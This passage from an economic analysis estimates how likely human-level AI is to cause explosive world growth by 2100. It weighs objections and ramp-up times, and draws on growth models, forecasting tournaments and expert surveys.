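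In the middle row, the outcome depends on Φ, a number that combines the returns to research with the share of income that goes to capital. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. It is 2.06 for the computer version and 0.95 for the private-business version. In the private-business version, Φ would exceed 1 if capital's long-run share of income were 38 percent rather than 36, and the share was 42 percent in the paper's own data for 2023. The explosion would still be slow if Φ were only just above 1. The 19 percent growth rate is just as sensitive to the assumption that population grows by 1 percent a year forever. With a constant population and Φ below 1, long-run growth in this version would fall to zero.

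In the private-business runs, human-level AI hasn't arrived by 2100. People still do essential work because machines have improved only as fast as they did in the past. A forecaster who lowers the growth link because of these results is therefore counting doubts about arrival twice. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) uses the paper to illustrate why the two camps disagree, citing its predictions that output will be 4 percent higher by 2040 and that an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Much of that disagreement is about how soon AI will be able to do the remaining work. *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), for example, predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 on the grounds that automation will happen sooner than Jones allows.

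The row with a permanent 3 percent of human tasks is more relevant to the growth link, and even there a long burst of growth is possible. Going from 81 percent automated to 97 percent cuts the share of human tasks by a factor of 6.3. With σ at 0.3, this eventually multiplies output per person by about 6.3^(1/0.7), or 14, which is what ten years of 30 percent growth requires. Growth would pass the ten-year test only if nearly all of the gain came within about a decade. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, stresses that the vast majority of weak links must be eliminated before growth accelerates, which delays the large gains. But growth that accelerates late can still become explosive by 2100, and gains that arrive together at the end make a short burst more likely.

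### Work that people want people to do

People might still do some jobs even if machines could do them well. Parents may want a person to look after their children, and few people would pay to watch robots play tennis. Trammell and Korinek add religious services, the arts and human oversight of AI.

How much this slows growth depends on how people spend their money as they get richer. If they always spend 20 percent of it on human services, and the quantity of those services stays the same, everything else would have to grow by about 39 percent a year for total output to grow by 30 percent, which is harder but not impossible. If people instead spent an ever larger share on human services, growth would eventually fall to the rate at which those services improved. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and it helps to explain why live theatre costs so much more than a streamed film.

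History offers some support for the milder case. People still spend money on horses and sailing boats, but these no longer limit transport.

Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) is a theoretical study of growth after AGI, which here means AI that can do all economically valuable work using computing power. Restrepo separates "bottleneck" work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which it can grow without. As computing power expands, the economy automates all bottleneck work, but people may keep some supplementary work. Output eventually becomes a weighted sum of computing power and human labour, so growth comes from adding computing power. Wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

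This result helps explain why surviving human jobs need not prevent explosive growth. People could still work as musicians and priests without their numbers limiting the production of houses or medicine. But we can't use Restrepo's distinction to determine in advance whether work such as childcare is supplementary. The growth rate also depends on how fast people can expand computing power once it makes up most of the economy. The stock of Nvidia's AI chips has recently doubled about every ten months, but spending on information-processing equipment is still less than 2 percent of American output. Doubling that fast would be much harder if the share were already 50 percent.

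### Regulation and physical limits

Governments could stop explosive growth without banning AI. If they required a human doctor or judge to approve every decision, the speed of those people's work would limit growth. Governments could also regulate the training of the largest AI systems, which takes huge data centres that are easy to find and inspect.

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation would probably delay explosive growth rather than prevent it. They liken AI more to nuclear weapons, which spread despite arms control, than to nuclear power, which regulation held back. The economic and military rewards of AI would be enormous, and better software would make it cheaper to train and harder to police. They also point to Britain's attempts to keep skilled workers and machinery from leaving the country. Smugglers carried machines and blueprints abroad from the 1780s until the government gave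 up in the 1840s.

The British example is weaker than it looks, because Britain was trying to keep a profitable technology for itself. A government that feared AI would also try to limit its use at home, and might cooperate with other governments that shared the fear. But if human-level AI arrived by mid-century, the government would have to keep those limits in place for decades.

Physical resources must eventually limit growth. About 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land are built up. If built-up land had to expand in proportion to output, there would be room for 16 years of growth at 30 percent a year. After ten years, built-up land would cover a fifth of all habitable land, which people would surely resist. Producing more output per square kilometre would reduce the land needed. Energy leaves more room for growth, since sunlight reaches the Earth's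 surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use energy. If energy use grew at 30 percent a year, it would take about 32 years to match the energy arriving as sunlight.

Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated the chance of a new bottleneck without specifying what it would be. Growth has sped up about 30-fold since the early agricultural era, or 1.5 tenfold increases, and one major bottleneck appeared in that time, when population stopped responding to output. From this, a version of Laplace's rule gives a 40 percent chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up tenfold again. They settle on a much lower figure after looking at particular resources. One past bottleneck is very little evidence, but the 40 percent estimate is still a useful reason not to assume that a list of known obstacles is complete.

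Building factories and power stations also takes time. China's economy grew by about 15 percent in its fastest years, so explosive growth would require roughly twice the fastest pace on record for a large economy. AI workers could help with the construction, but concrete would still take time to set.

### Buyers for the output

Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) objects that most economic studies of AI examine how far it can raise productivity, but seldom what people would want the extra output for. A related worry is that if wages shrink to a tiny share of the economy, most people may be unable to buy what the machines produce.

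In growth models, output can explode even if most people get little of the income. Whatever the economy produces is income for somebody, and the owners of machines can spend theirs on more machines. That investment counts towards GWP. Governments could also tax the owners and redistribute the money. In practice, firms might not invest if they expected no customers, and a deep slump could interrupt growth for years. Such slumps would have to happen repeatedly to keep growth below 30 percent until 2100.

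The possibility that people will run out of wants is harder to dismiss. Trammell and Korinek show that people keep saving enough for growth to accelerate, provided their willingness to postpone consumption doesn't fall too quickly as they get richer. If people lost nearly all interest in having more, they would stop investing and the acceleration would end. Nobody knows whether that would happen at ten or a thousand times today's income. But ten years of explosive growth would raise the world's average income fourteenfold, to a level not far beyond what the rich already spend, so it probably wouldn't exhaust people's wants.

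### Models outside their tested range

Economists built these models to explain economies in which people do most of the work and growth is a few percent a year. In the debate Asterisk published, one side argued that the further an economy moves from those conditions, the more likely it is that some once-harmless simplification will matter. Tamay Besiroglu replied that growth has accelerated by about this much before, with farming and with industry, and that poorer countries have often grown at double-digit rates while catching up.

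The examples are only partial evidence that growth could explode. Countries that catch up can copy existing technology, whereas a world economy growing by 30 percent a year would have to invent new technology or build vast numbers of AI workers. The earlier accelerations also took centuries.

Current economic data can't settle the question either. Trammell and Korinek report that growth isn't rising and that capital still complements labour more than it replaces it. But if a sudden burst of automated research starts the explosion, economic statistics would give little warning. The lack of warning signs therefore isn't strong evidence against explosive growth, though it isn't evidence for it either. Because the models are untested, a forecaster should probably move the probability that human-level AI would cause explosive growth away from both 0 and 100 percent.

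### Five assumptions for growth within 15 years

The economists Moll and Imas (2026) accept most of the theory behind very fast growth but argue against expecting it soon in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* They think AI's abilities are already exploding and agree that standard growth models place no limit on growth rates. But they consider growth above 10 percent "extremely unlikely" in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, and Moll has a bet on a similar question. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, which would double incomes in about 15 years, while 30 percent growth would multiply them by 51 over the same period.

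In their view, double-digit growth requires all of the following:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People continue to spend heavily on the things that AI automates. They don't shift their spending to messy jobs, human relationships, scarce physical goods or anything else that still needs people.
3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
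5. Technology improves explosively because AI automates research and development.

The list is a good guide to what could go wrong, but some items are stricter than they need to be. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that cheap enough AI workers could produce 30 percent growth with no improvement in technology, so explosive technological progress isn't necessary. Nor does every good have to be fully automated. In the weak-link example, output rises at least tenfold even though people still do a tenth of the tasks. To prevent explosive growth, cyberattacks would have to cause damage that grew with the economy, since a single disaster would reduce output only once. Jones thinks that is a real danger in an economy of weak links, where damage to one link can greatly reduce output.

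Their case is strongest on the assumption of fast, economy-wide automation, because 15 years is very little time to rebuild an economy. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) has growth reaching only 15 percent by 2030 even in its "extreme" scenario, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work.

Moll and Imas say they make no claim about 2080 or 2100. Someone could agree with all their claims about the 2030s and still think explosive growth likely by the end of the century. Slow adoption is a much weaker objection over 75 years, while human preferences and scarce resources could limit growth at any date. The five assumptions also depend on one another, so multiplying their separate probabilities could give far too low a result.

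### How likely the objections are to succeed

Erdil and Besiroglu give a verbal rating to the chance that each objection would block explosive growth. Six of their ratings are:

| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Governments restrict the training or use of AI | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or another input runs short | Unlikely |
| AI automates tasks too slowly | Unlikely |
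| People can't get AI to do reliably what they intend | Unlikely |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Unlikely |
| Research proves harder than expected | Very unlikely |

Even if each obstacle is unlikely to block explosive growth, the chance that at least one does can be high. For example, if each "unlikely" objection had a 15 percent chance of blocking growth, the "very unlikely" one had a 5 percent chance, and all were independent, the chance that none of them blocked it would be 0.85^5 × 0.95, or 42 percent. But they aren't independent. Several of them work by leaving people with essential tasks, so they all become more serious if σ is low. If the obstacles overlapped completely, the chance of avoiding them all would be 85 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Their figure for the growth link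 would have to be at least about 50 percent, because a conditional probability can't be lower than the joint probability. A figure not far above 50 percent seems reasonable, since there may be obstacles nobody has listed.

From theory alone, a 40 to 70 percent probability that human-level AI would cause explosive growth is defensible, if "explosive" means a single year of 30 percent growth. This assumes the AI can do physical as well as cognitive work. A much lower figure is hard to justify given the mathematics of full automation, and a much higher one seems overconfident given the uncertainty about weak links and regulation. If the definition instead requires more than ten years of 30 percent growth in output per person, 30 to 60 percent is more suitable, because output per person would have to rise fourteenfold before any of these obstacles slowed growth.

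## How long growth would take to reach 30 percent

A forecast of explosive growth by 2100 must include a ramp-up time, the number of years between the arrival of human-level AI and the first year of explosive growth. Human-level AI that arrived in 2098 might add almost nothing to the probability of explosive growth by 2100, even if it were certain to cause such growth eventually.

Ramp-up time includes building and installing machines, but not inventing them. If engineers still can't design a robot that lays bricks well, human-level AI in the full sense hasn't arrived. Once they have a working design, the years factories take to make a billion of those robots count as ramp-up. A forecaster who has already lowered the probability of arrival because robots are hard to design shouldn't also lengthen the ramp-up for that reason.

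### Why Davidson chose 2080

Davidson's 2080 deadline allows two decades for growth to reach 30 percent. In the appendix on Coefficient Giving's website, he writes that he hasn't looked into the question in depth. The growth models he studied suggest "a few decades", because the economy needs a great many robots before its growth rate changes much. The first million add little to a workforce of billions. Research has the same delay, because adding machines speeds it up in proportion only once machines do most of it.

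He called the deadline conservative because he expected growth to build up much faster, though he doesn't give his reasons in the report. The deadline is a compromise between that hunch and models in which growth builds up slowly. "A few decades" could just as well mean thirty years, which would move the deadline to 2070.

### An example with machines alone

A simple calculation shows how much the ramp-up depends on technology. Take again the economy in which machines have replaced all workers, Y = A × K. Its stock of machines grows at s × A − d, where s is the share of output that people invest and d is the share of machines that wears out each year. If A, the yearly output of each dollar of machinery, also grows at the rate g, output grows at about

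g + s × A − d

Let s be 25 percent, d be 5 percent and A start at one third, so that three dollars of machinery produce a dollar of output a year. If g is 2 percent, output grows by 5.3 percent a year at first. Growth reaches 30 percent when A is 1.32, because 0.02 + 0.25 × 1.32 − 0.05 = 0.30. That is almost four times the starting value, and A takes about 70 years to reach it when growing at 2 percent a year.

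| Growth of A | Output growth at first | Value of A needed | Years to 30% growth | Years if people invest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 5.3% | 1.32 | 70 | 34 |
| 5% a year | 8.3% | 1.20 | 26 | 12 |
| 10% a year | 13.3% | 1.00 | 12 | 4 |

The first four columns assume 25 percent investment. For growth to become explosive by 2100, AI would have to arrive by 2030 in the slowest case and by 2088 in the fastest.

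Some of the simplifications make these times too long. In the example, A grows at a constant rate, although machines that did research would presumably make it grow faster and faster. People also keep investing the same share of output, although they would have good reason to invest more when machines became so profitable. Other simplifications make the times too short. Machines replace every worker on the first day and immediately produce as much as people and machines once did together. Land never runs short, nobody waits for a building permit, and a factory starts work as soon as someone pays for it.

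### A sum instead of a deadline

A single deadline treats AI that arrives in 2079 as early enough and AI that arrives in 2081 as too late. A more accurate method divides the century into periods. For each period, the forecaster multiplies the chance that AI arrives then by the chance that the ramp-up finishes by 2100, and adds up the results:

arrival link = a₁ × c₁ + a₂ × c₂ + a₃ × c₃ + …

Here a is the chance of arrival in a given period, and c is the chance that growth then reaches 30 percent by 2100. Estimates of c should assume that growth would explode eventually, because the growth link already accounts for the chance that it never does.

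With invented numbers for three successive periods:

| Period | Chance AI arrives | Chance the ramp-up finishes by 2100 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | 95% | 47.5% |
| Middle | 20% | 70% | 14.0% |
| Late | 10% | 20% | 2.0% |
| Total | 80% | | 63.5% |

A deadline at the end of the middle period would give 50 + 20, or 70 percent. That figure wrongly includes 8.5 points for AI that arrives before the deadline but too late for the ramp-up to finish, and it leaves out 2 points for late arrivals with a quick ramp-up. The sum, which corrects both errors, is 63.5 percent. With a growth link of 55 percent, the probability of explosive growth through AI would be 38.5 percent using the deadline and 34.9 percent using the sum.

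The deadline method can also give too low a probability. If the arrival chances were 10, 20 and 50 percent, it would give 30 percent, while the sum would give 33.5 percent. The choice of method matters most to someone who expects AI late in the century or a ramp-up of several decades. Both methods give nearly the same answer for someone who expects AI by 2045 and a ten-year ramp-up.

### Cognitive work in the 2020s

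Several published models follow growth year by year. Korinek and colleagues built the most cautious one at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. It has three scenarios for the American economy up to the start of 2030, but Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to them.

In the model, AI makes workers more productive at some tasks and takes over others. Its effect depends on the product of three quantities: the share of work that AI can affect, the share of that work for which people use it, and the gain in productivity when they do.

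| Scenario for 2030 | Work AI can affect | Share of it done with AI | Gain in productivity | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 35% | 2.4% |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 57% | 5.4% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 123% | 15.4% |

Without AI, growth would be 2 percent. In the extreme scenario, AI handles 30 percent of all work (0.5 × 0.6), and the stock of capital is 56 percent larger than it would otherwise be. Faster research contributes very little, raising the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030. This is because researchers still depend on physical work such as running experiments, and the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. Korinek and colleagues therefore regard their estimate of AI's effect on innovation as a lower bound.

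Growth of 15 percent is half the explosive threshold, and this model can't show how an economy would get from 15 to 30 percent. It leaves out advances in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. Since AI can affect only cognitive jobs, about 62 percent of employment, the burst of growth would presumably fade once AI had taken over most of that work, unless capable robots followed. Still, growth in the extreme scenario rises from an ordinary rate to 15 percent in less than four years, well before AI can do everything.

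### Epoch AI's GATE model

Growth rises much faster in GATE, the Epoch AI simulation that links growth to the share of tasks AI can do. Its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop:

1. People invest in computer chips and in research on hardware and software.
2. The extra computing power lets AI do more kinds of task and run more "digital workers".
3. Output rises, and people invest part of the increase in more computing power.

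In the model, a planner chooses the investments that give people the most consumption over time. Costs rise when computing capacity expands quickly, but the planner has no competitors and no shareholders worried about risk. The model also assumes that software can replace people at every task without a robot body. It leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which could make the modeled growth too slow, especially after full automation.

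The default run is far too fast. According to Epoch AI, the planner would have put $25 trillion into AI in 2025, fifty times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. World growth would be 23 percent in 2027, which Epoch AI itself considers extremely unlikely. It looks even less likely than that, because world growth is still near 3 percent in 2026.

Epoch AI then added three obstacles: developers invest less because others share the benefits of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and workers who lose their jobs never move to other tasks. With these obstacles, growth is 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it still becomes explosive at around full automation. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's announcement of the model, describes growth of 2 to 20 times the recent average, or roughly 6 to 60 percent a year, with the gains arriving over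 about a decade. Epoch AI also warns there against reading the results as precise predictions.

In the default run, people build computing capacity while AI is still improving, so growth passes 30 percent before AI can do every task, and no ramp-up remains after human-level AI. Davidson's estimate of a few decades comes from models in which people accumulate robots only after robots first appear. If AI takes over work gradually, much of the ramp-up could be finished by the time it reaches human level. After a sudden breakthrough in the 2080s, with few chips and robots already in place, all of that building would still have to be done.

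### Factories that build factories

AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates how fast physical production could grow, using input-output tables, the American government's record of what each industry buys from every other. Analysts can use these tables to work out how much steel, electricity and machinery an economy needs to make more of its own equipment. The essay's estimate is that physical output would double about once a year if machines also did all the work. This assumes that AI able to do cognitive work could do physical work too, because the necessary machinery is fairly easy to build.

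Doubling every year is growth of 100 percent, more than three times the explosive threshold. In the Y = A × K example, with A at one third and 5 percent of machines wearing out each year, growth would at first be only 28 percent, even if people invested everything they produced. Part of the difference is probably that capital in the whole economy includes houses, offices and roads, which robots would not have to duplicate to make more robots.

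GWP would grow more slowly than physical output if the rest of the economy lagged behind. If physical goods made up a third of GWP and doubled in a year while everything else grew by 3 percent, GWP would grow by about 35 percent. If they made up a quarter, GWP would grow by about 27 percent. Goods would become cheaper as they became plentiful, so their share of GWP would tend to fall.

The annual doubling also applies only after full automation. Denain and Rivière, in *How fast could robot production scale up*, imagine robots suddenly becoming able to do most manual work. Demand would be almost unlimited, but production would lag behind because factories would still have to build each robot from physical parts. Suppose factories made a million capable robots in the first year. If production doubled every year, the total would pass a billion in ten years. If it rose by 50 percent a year, it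 would take more than fifteen. Both would fit within Davidson's twenty years, though the slower rate would leave less than five years for other delays.

### Slow adoption

New technologies have usually spread slowly, and electrification took about 70 years. Korinek and colleagues also cite historical research showing that earlier technologies spread much more slowly than AI chatbots have recently. For growth to reach 30 percent by 2100, human-level AI would have to arrive by 2060 if the ramp-up took 40 years, or by 2030 if it took 70.

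Korinek said in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that even impressive AI has no economic effect if nobody uses it. In late 2025, 18 percent of American firms, employing 32 percent of workers, used AI, but most used it for only a few tasks. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of work and that people used it for 10 percent of that, or 1.4 percent of all work. Their extreme scenario requires that figure to rise about twentyfold in three and a half years.

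This makes explosive growth by the early 2030s hard to believe. It is weaker evidence about 2100, partly because human-level AI could spread faster than electricity did. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but human-level AI could do much of the work of reorganizing firms itself, and an AI that replaces a remote worker can use the computers and software the firm already has. New firms built around AI could also displace firms that are slow to adopt it. But people would still decide how far to trust AI with a court case or a power station, and those decisions might take a generation.

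Today's ordinary growth is weak evidence about which path the economy is on. If AI is involved in 1.4 percent of work and makes that work 35 to 57 percent more productive, it has raised the productivity of the whole American economy by only a few tenths of a percent. In the Anthropic Institute model, almost all the difference between the modest and extreme scenarios appears after 2027, so growth figures for 2026 would be much the same in both. Figures for 2029 should be far more informative, at least about the fastest paths.

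### Tenfold faster technology

AI researchers have answered a similar question. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked them to suppose that high-level machine intelligence existed and to estimate the probability that it would make global technological progress dramatically faster, for example ten times as fast. The median answer from 298 researchers was 20 percent within two years and 80 percent within thirty. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the same two medians for the 2016 and 2022 surveys, despite years of rapid progress in AI.

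Most respondents expected a large acceleration, but not an immediate one. A straight line between the two medians reaches 50 percent at 16 years, though this is only a rough estimate because respondents weren't asked about the years in between.

AI Impacts asked another 299 researchers about the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast in under five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct, while the straight line gives only about 26 percent for a speed-up within five years. The questions differ, because an argument that something could happen may be correct even if it never does, but the gap is a good reason not to rely on the exact figures.

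Even after technological progress speeds up, explosive growth can take years to arrive. Productivity in the United States has grown by about 1 percent a year since the Second World War, so a tenfold speed-up would mean about 10 percent. In the Y = A × K example, output growth takes 12 years to reach 30 percent when A grows by 10 percent a year. Suppose that A grows by 1 percent a year until the speed-up and by 10 percent afterwards. If the speed-up comes two years after human-level AI, output growth reaches 30 percent about 13 years after human-level AI, compared with about 26 years if the speed-up comes after 16 years and about 38 if it comes after 30. If human-level AI arrived in 2080, the speed-up would have to come within about nine years for growth to reach 30 percent by 2100, unless people invested more than a quarter of output.

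On this evidence, Davidson's twenty years is a reasonable central allowance for the ramp-up but not a conservative one. Models in which machines accumulate gradually while AI improves support a shorter ramp-up, and the survey answers combined with a fixed investment rate support a somewhat longer one. How much the ramp-up time affects the arrival link depends on when AI is likely to arrive. The table applies several ramp-up times to the 2026 forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, with linear interpolation between the reported dates. The panel's forecasts are for AI that does non-physical work, so the probabilities for AI that can also do physical work would be lower.

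| Ramp-up time | Latest useful arrival | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2095 | 77% |
| 13 years | 2087 | 73% |
| 20 years | 2080 | 69% |
| 26 years | 2074 | 65% |
| 38 years | 2062 | 56% |
| 70 years | 2030 | Under 20% |

Varying the ramp-up time between 5 and 26 years changes the arrival link by at most 12 percentage points, which is less than the effect of disagreement about when AI will arrive. If the ramp-up were as slow as electrification, most of the panel's arrival dates would be too late for growth to reach 30 percent by 2100.

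## What surveys, tournaments and bets imply about each link

Theory alone supports a growth link of 40 to 70 percent for a single year of 30 percent growth. Forecasters' answers imply values from under 4 percent to about 75 percent, although both of those figures come from questions with a lower threshold of 15 percent growth. The result depends on who answered, and at least as much on how the question defined human-level AI.

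### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, probably with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) and some of the Institute's own posts give those figures, but Hadshar has them the other way round. Only a minority of the experts specialised in AI, and the rest worked on nuclear weapons, biological risks or threats to humanity in general.

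A forecasting tournament cannot wait until 2100 to pay its winners. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the prize money therefore rewarded other things, such as arguments that persuaded other participants, accurate forecasts of nearer events, and accurate predictions of other participants' forecasts. Rewarding these predictions gives participants a reason to study the opposing case, but it also rewards knowing what the group believes, which helps accuracy only if the group is right.

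One question was whether world output in some year by 2100 would be more than 15 percent above its earlier peak. Another was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. The last column shows the median for the first question divided by the median for the second.

| Group | Growth above 15% by 2100 | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | Ratio |
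|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% | 74.8% | 3.7% |
| All experts | 19% | 85% | 22% |
| AI experts | 25% | 87% | 29% |

The AI experts' 25 percent is the median of only five answers. Published accounts give slightly different figures for the other groups, but the differences are too small to matter. Some quote 16.9 percent for all experts, which is the median for those who also completed a later survey. Some quote 3 percent for superforecasters, which is their answer in that later survey. Asterisk gives the superforecasters' final median as 2.5 percent, without explaining why it differs from Hadshar's 2.75 percent.

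Since 30 percent growth is a harder test, a consistent superforecaster at the median would give it at most 2.75 percent.

### Why the implied growth link is so uncertain

The tournament asked about growth from any cause, so its growth probabilities include cases without AGI. Dividing a single forecaster's growth probability by the same forecaster's AGI probability therefore gives only an upper limit on the chance of 15 percent growth by 2100 given AGI by 2100. That chance can be lower than the growth link used here, because it includes cases where AGI arrives too late for growth to build up.

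Bostrom saying that AGI exists is a poor proxy for human-level AI existing. He could reasonably say so when AGI was still too expensive to replace most workers, or when robots still couldn't do most physical work. A superforecaster who expected that kind of AGI could give a low probability of rapid growth without doubting that cheap, fully capable machines would cause it.

The Institute's follow-up survey, which ran from November 2022 to February 2023, used a definition much closer to human-level AI. It counted AGI as having arrived if cheap AI could fully substitute for human labour, or if AI caused an equally profound transformation. The survey also asked about "transformative AI", which it defined as growth above 15 percent. The implied growth links are far higher:

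| Group | AGI by 2070 | Growth above 15% by 2070 | Ratio | Growth above 15% by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 13% | 3.75% | 29% | 3% |
| All experts | 25% | 16% | 64% | 10% |
| AI experts | 20% | 15% | 75% | 5% |

We estimate that the stricter definition of AGI accounts for a little over half of the superforecasters' rise from under 4 to 29 percent, in proportional terms. They gave a 20.5 percent chance of Bostrom affirming that AGI exists by 2050 and 74.8 percent by 2100, and a straight line between the two gives about 42 percent by 2070. Dividing the 3.75 percent growth forecast by 42 percent gives 9 percent, while dividing it by the survey's 13 percent gives 29 percent. The rest of the rise comes from the earlier date and the slightly higher growth forecast.

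The stricter definition also raises the ratio for a less useful reason, which is that it includes some of the growth the ratio is supposed to measure. Under this definition, an AI that transformed the economy would count as AGI even if it couldn't replace all workers.

Ratios of medians are rough in any case, because the median answers to two questions can come from different people. Imagine three forecasters:

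| Forecaster | AGI | Rapid growth | Own ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| Second | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Third | 90% | 9% | 10% |
| Median | 80% | 10% | 50% |

Dividing the median growth forecast by the median AGI forecast gives 12.5 percent, although two of the three people put the growth link at 50 percent. The Institute could avoid this problem by calculating each person's ratio before taking the median.

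In the last column of the survey results, every group's median probability of growth above 15 percent by 2100 is lower than its median for 2070. It should be at least as high, because growth above 15 percent by 2070 also counts as growth above 15 percent by 2100. If the same people answered both questions, some of them must have given inconsistent answers, because consistent answers could not produce a lower median for 2100. The likely reason is that the 2070 question used the label "transformative AI" and the 2100 question mentioned only GDP. Respondents may have reacted to the label rather than its definition.

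Other answers in the survey also conflict. About 26 percent of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2070, but about 38 percent agreed that it would arrive within 50 years. The survey didn't reward accuracy and respondents didn't discuss their answers, so they may not have thought long about any of them.

The superforecasters' overall forecast is more reliable evidence of what they believed than any growth link we can derive from it. On three occasions they gave rapid growth a 2.75, 3 and 3.75 percent chance, while the derived link ranged from 4 to 29 percent. But the AGI part of that forecast is out of date. In 2022 they gave AGI a 13 percent chance by 2070. In the Institute's 2026 panel, the superforecasters' answers imply about a 40 percent chance by 2047, under a different but demanding definition of AGI.

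Early results give no reason to prefer superforecasters or experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares their forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and the two groups did about equally well. Accuracy on these questions is weak evidence of who will be right about 2100.

Forecasters on Metaculus gave explosive growth much higher odds. An undated estimate from 114 of them is that world output will first exceed 130 percent of its earlier peak in 2055. That suggests roughly even odds by mid-century, while superforecasters gave a less extreme event an almost 3 percent chance by 2100. The 69 forecasters who answered Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* expected growth of 25 percent 3.35 years after AGI, a much shorter ramp-up than Davidson's two decades. People choose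 which Metaculus questions to answer, and someone who thinks explosive growth will never happen may not bother to forecast its date.

### Economists and a world of rapid AI progress

A survey can ask directly what would happen to growth if AI became very capable, which avoids dividing medians. Karger and colleagues did this in their 2026 study of the American economy, surveying 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy research, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The questions took about eight hours to answer on average.

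The respondents are thoughtful but may not be typical. Only about 3 percent of the 4,866 invited experts completed the survey, and just two of the economists were from the especially well-known group, which included Nobel laureates. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region, which made little difference.

Respondents gave probabilities for three levels of AI progress by 2030. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people.

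| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do in 2030 | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Do half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day; unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% | 38.1% | 45.0% |
| Moderate | Do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; drive a taxi anywhere a person can | 47.4% | 45.9% | 42.4% |
| Rapid | Surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks; work as a robot in any home or factory | 14.0% | 16.1% | 12.6% |

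These are average probabilities, and the median economist gave the rapid scenario only 10 percent. By late 2026, AI often finished day-long software tasks, so the slow scenario now looks less likely, at least for software.

The rapid scenario is fairly close to human-level AI, though it requires AI to surpass people at "most" tasks rather than nearly all of them. Respondents forecast average annual growth in 2045–2049, almost two decades after AI had reached that level:

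| Group | Forecast without assuming a scenario | Forecast in the rapid scenario | Median 10th and 90th percentiles in the rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% and 7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% and 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% and 9.3% |

No group's median was close to 30 percent. The survey didn't ask for the probability of explosive growth, but the percentiles put an upper limit on it. One year of 30 percent growth and four years of 3 percent would average 7.9 percent, which is above the economists' median 90th percentile. An economist who gave that median answer therefore sees less than a 10 percent chance of even one explosive year in the United States between 2045 and 2049, if growth in the other years is at least 3 percent.

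Some respondents gave much more weight to extreme growth. In the rapid scenario, a quarter of the economists put their 90th percentile at 10 percent or more, and a quarter of the AI experts put theirs at 15.9 percent or more. Karger and colleagues compared these results with a February 2026 survey of the Institute's standing panel. In that survey, a quarter of the 126 AI experts gave a *best guess* of at least 11.1 percent growth for 2045–2049 in the rapid scenario, which would be extraordinary for a rich country even as a five-year average.

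The economists' written explanations mostly concern obstacles to using AI. Karger and colleagues report in their summary of the survey that economists cited the decades that electrification and computers took to raise productivity, the years needed to build power plants and data centres, and the drag from wars and ageing populations. Several doubted that any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever had. Others thought that growth would suffer if many people left the workforce, but this argument is weak in this scenario because machines could do much of their work.

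The forecasts may also be too close to past growth for reasons unrelated to the economists' arguments. The survey displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues suspect that these data influenced respondents too much. The 2018 survey of growth experts had a similar weakness. Some respondents to Karger and colleagues' survey also departed from the scenario, most often by assuming that robots would improve more slowly than software. Their low growth forecasts may therefore reflect doubts about AI that they were supposed to set aside.

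Even accurate answers would leave out much of the century. The 14 percent is the chance of very capable AI by 2030, so it can't be used as the probability of human-level AI by 2080. No one forecast what would happen if AI reached human level in 2045, either. Someone who expected a 26-year ramp-up might forecast fairly ordinary growth in the late 2040s and an explosion in 2056. An explosion could also begin outside the United States.

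But the long horizon doesn't remove all the conflict with theory. In the slowest version of the earlier example in which machines replace all workers, growth starts at 5.3 percent and takes 70 years to reach 30 percent. The median economist expects growth below 5.3 percent almost two decades after AI reaches the rapid scenario. These economists probably think that people will keep doing a good deal of essential work, or that businesses will be very slow to adopt AI's capabilities.

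### Disagreement about AI or about economics

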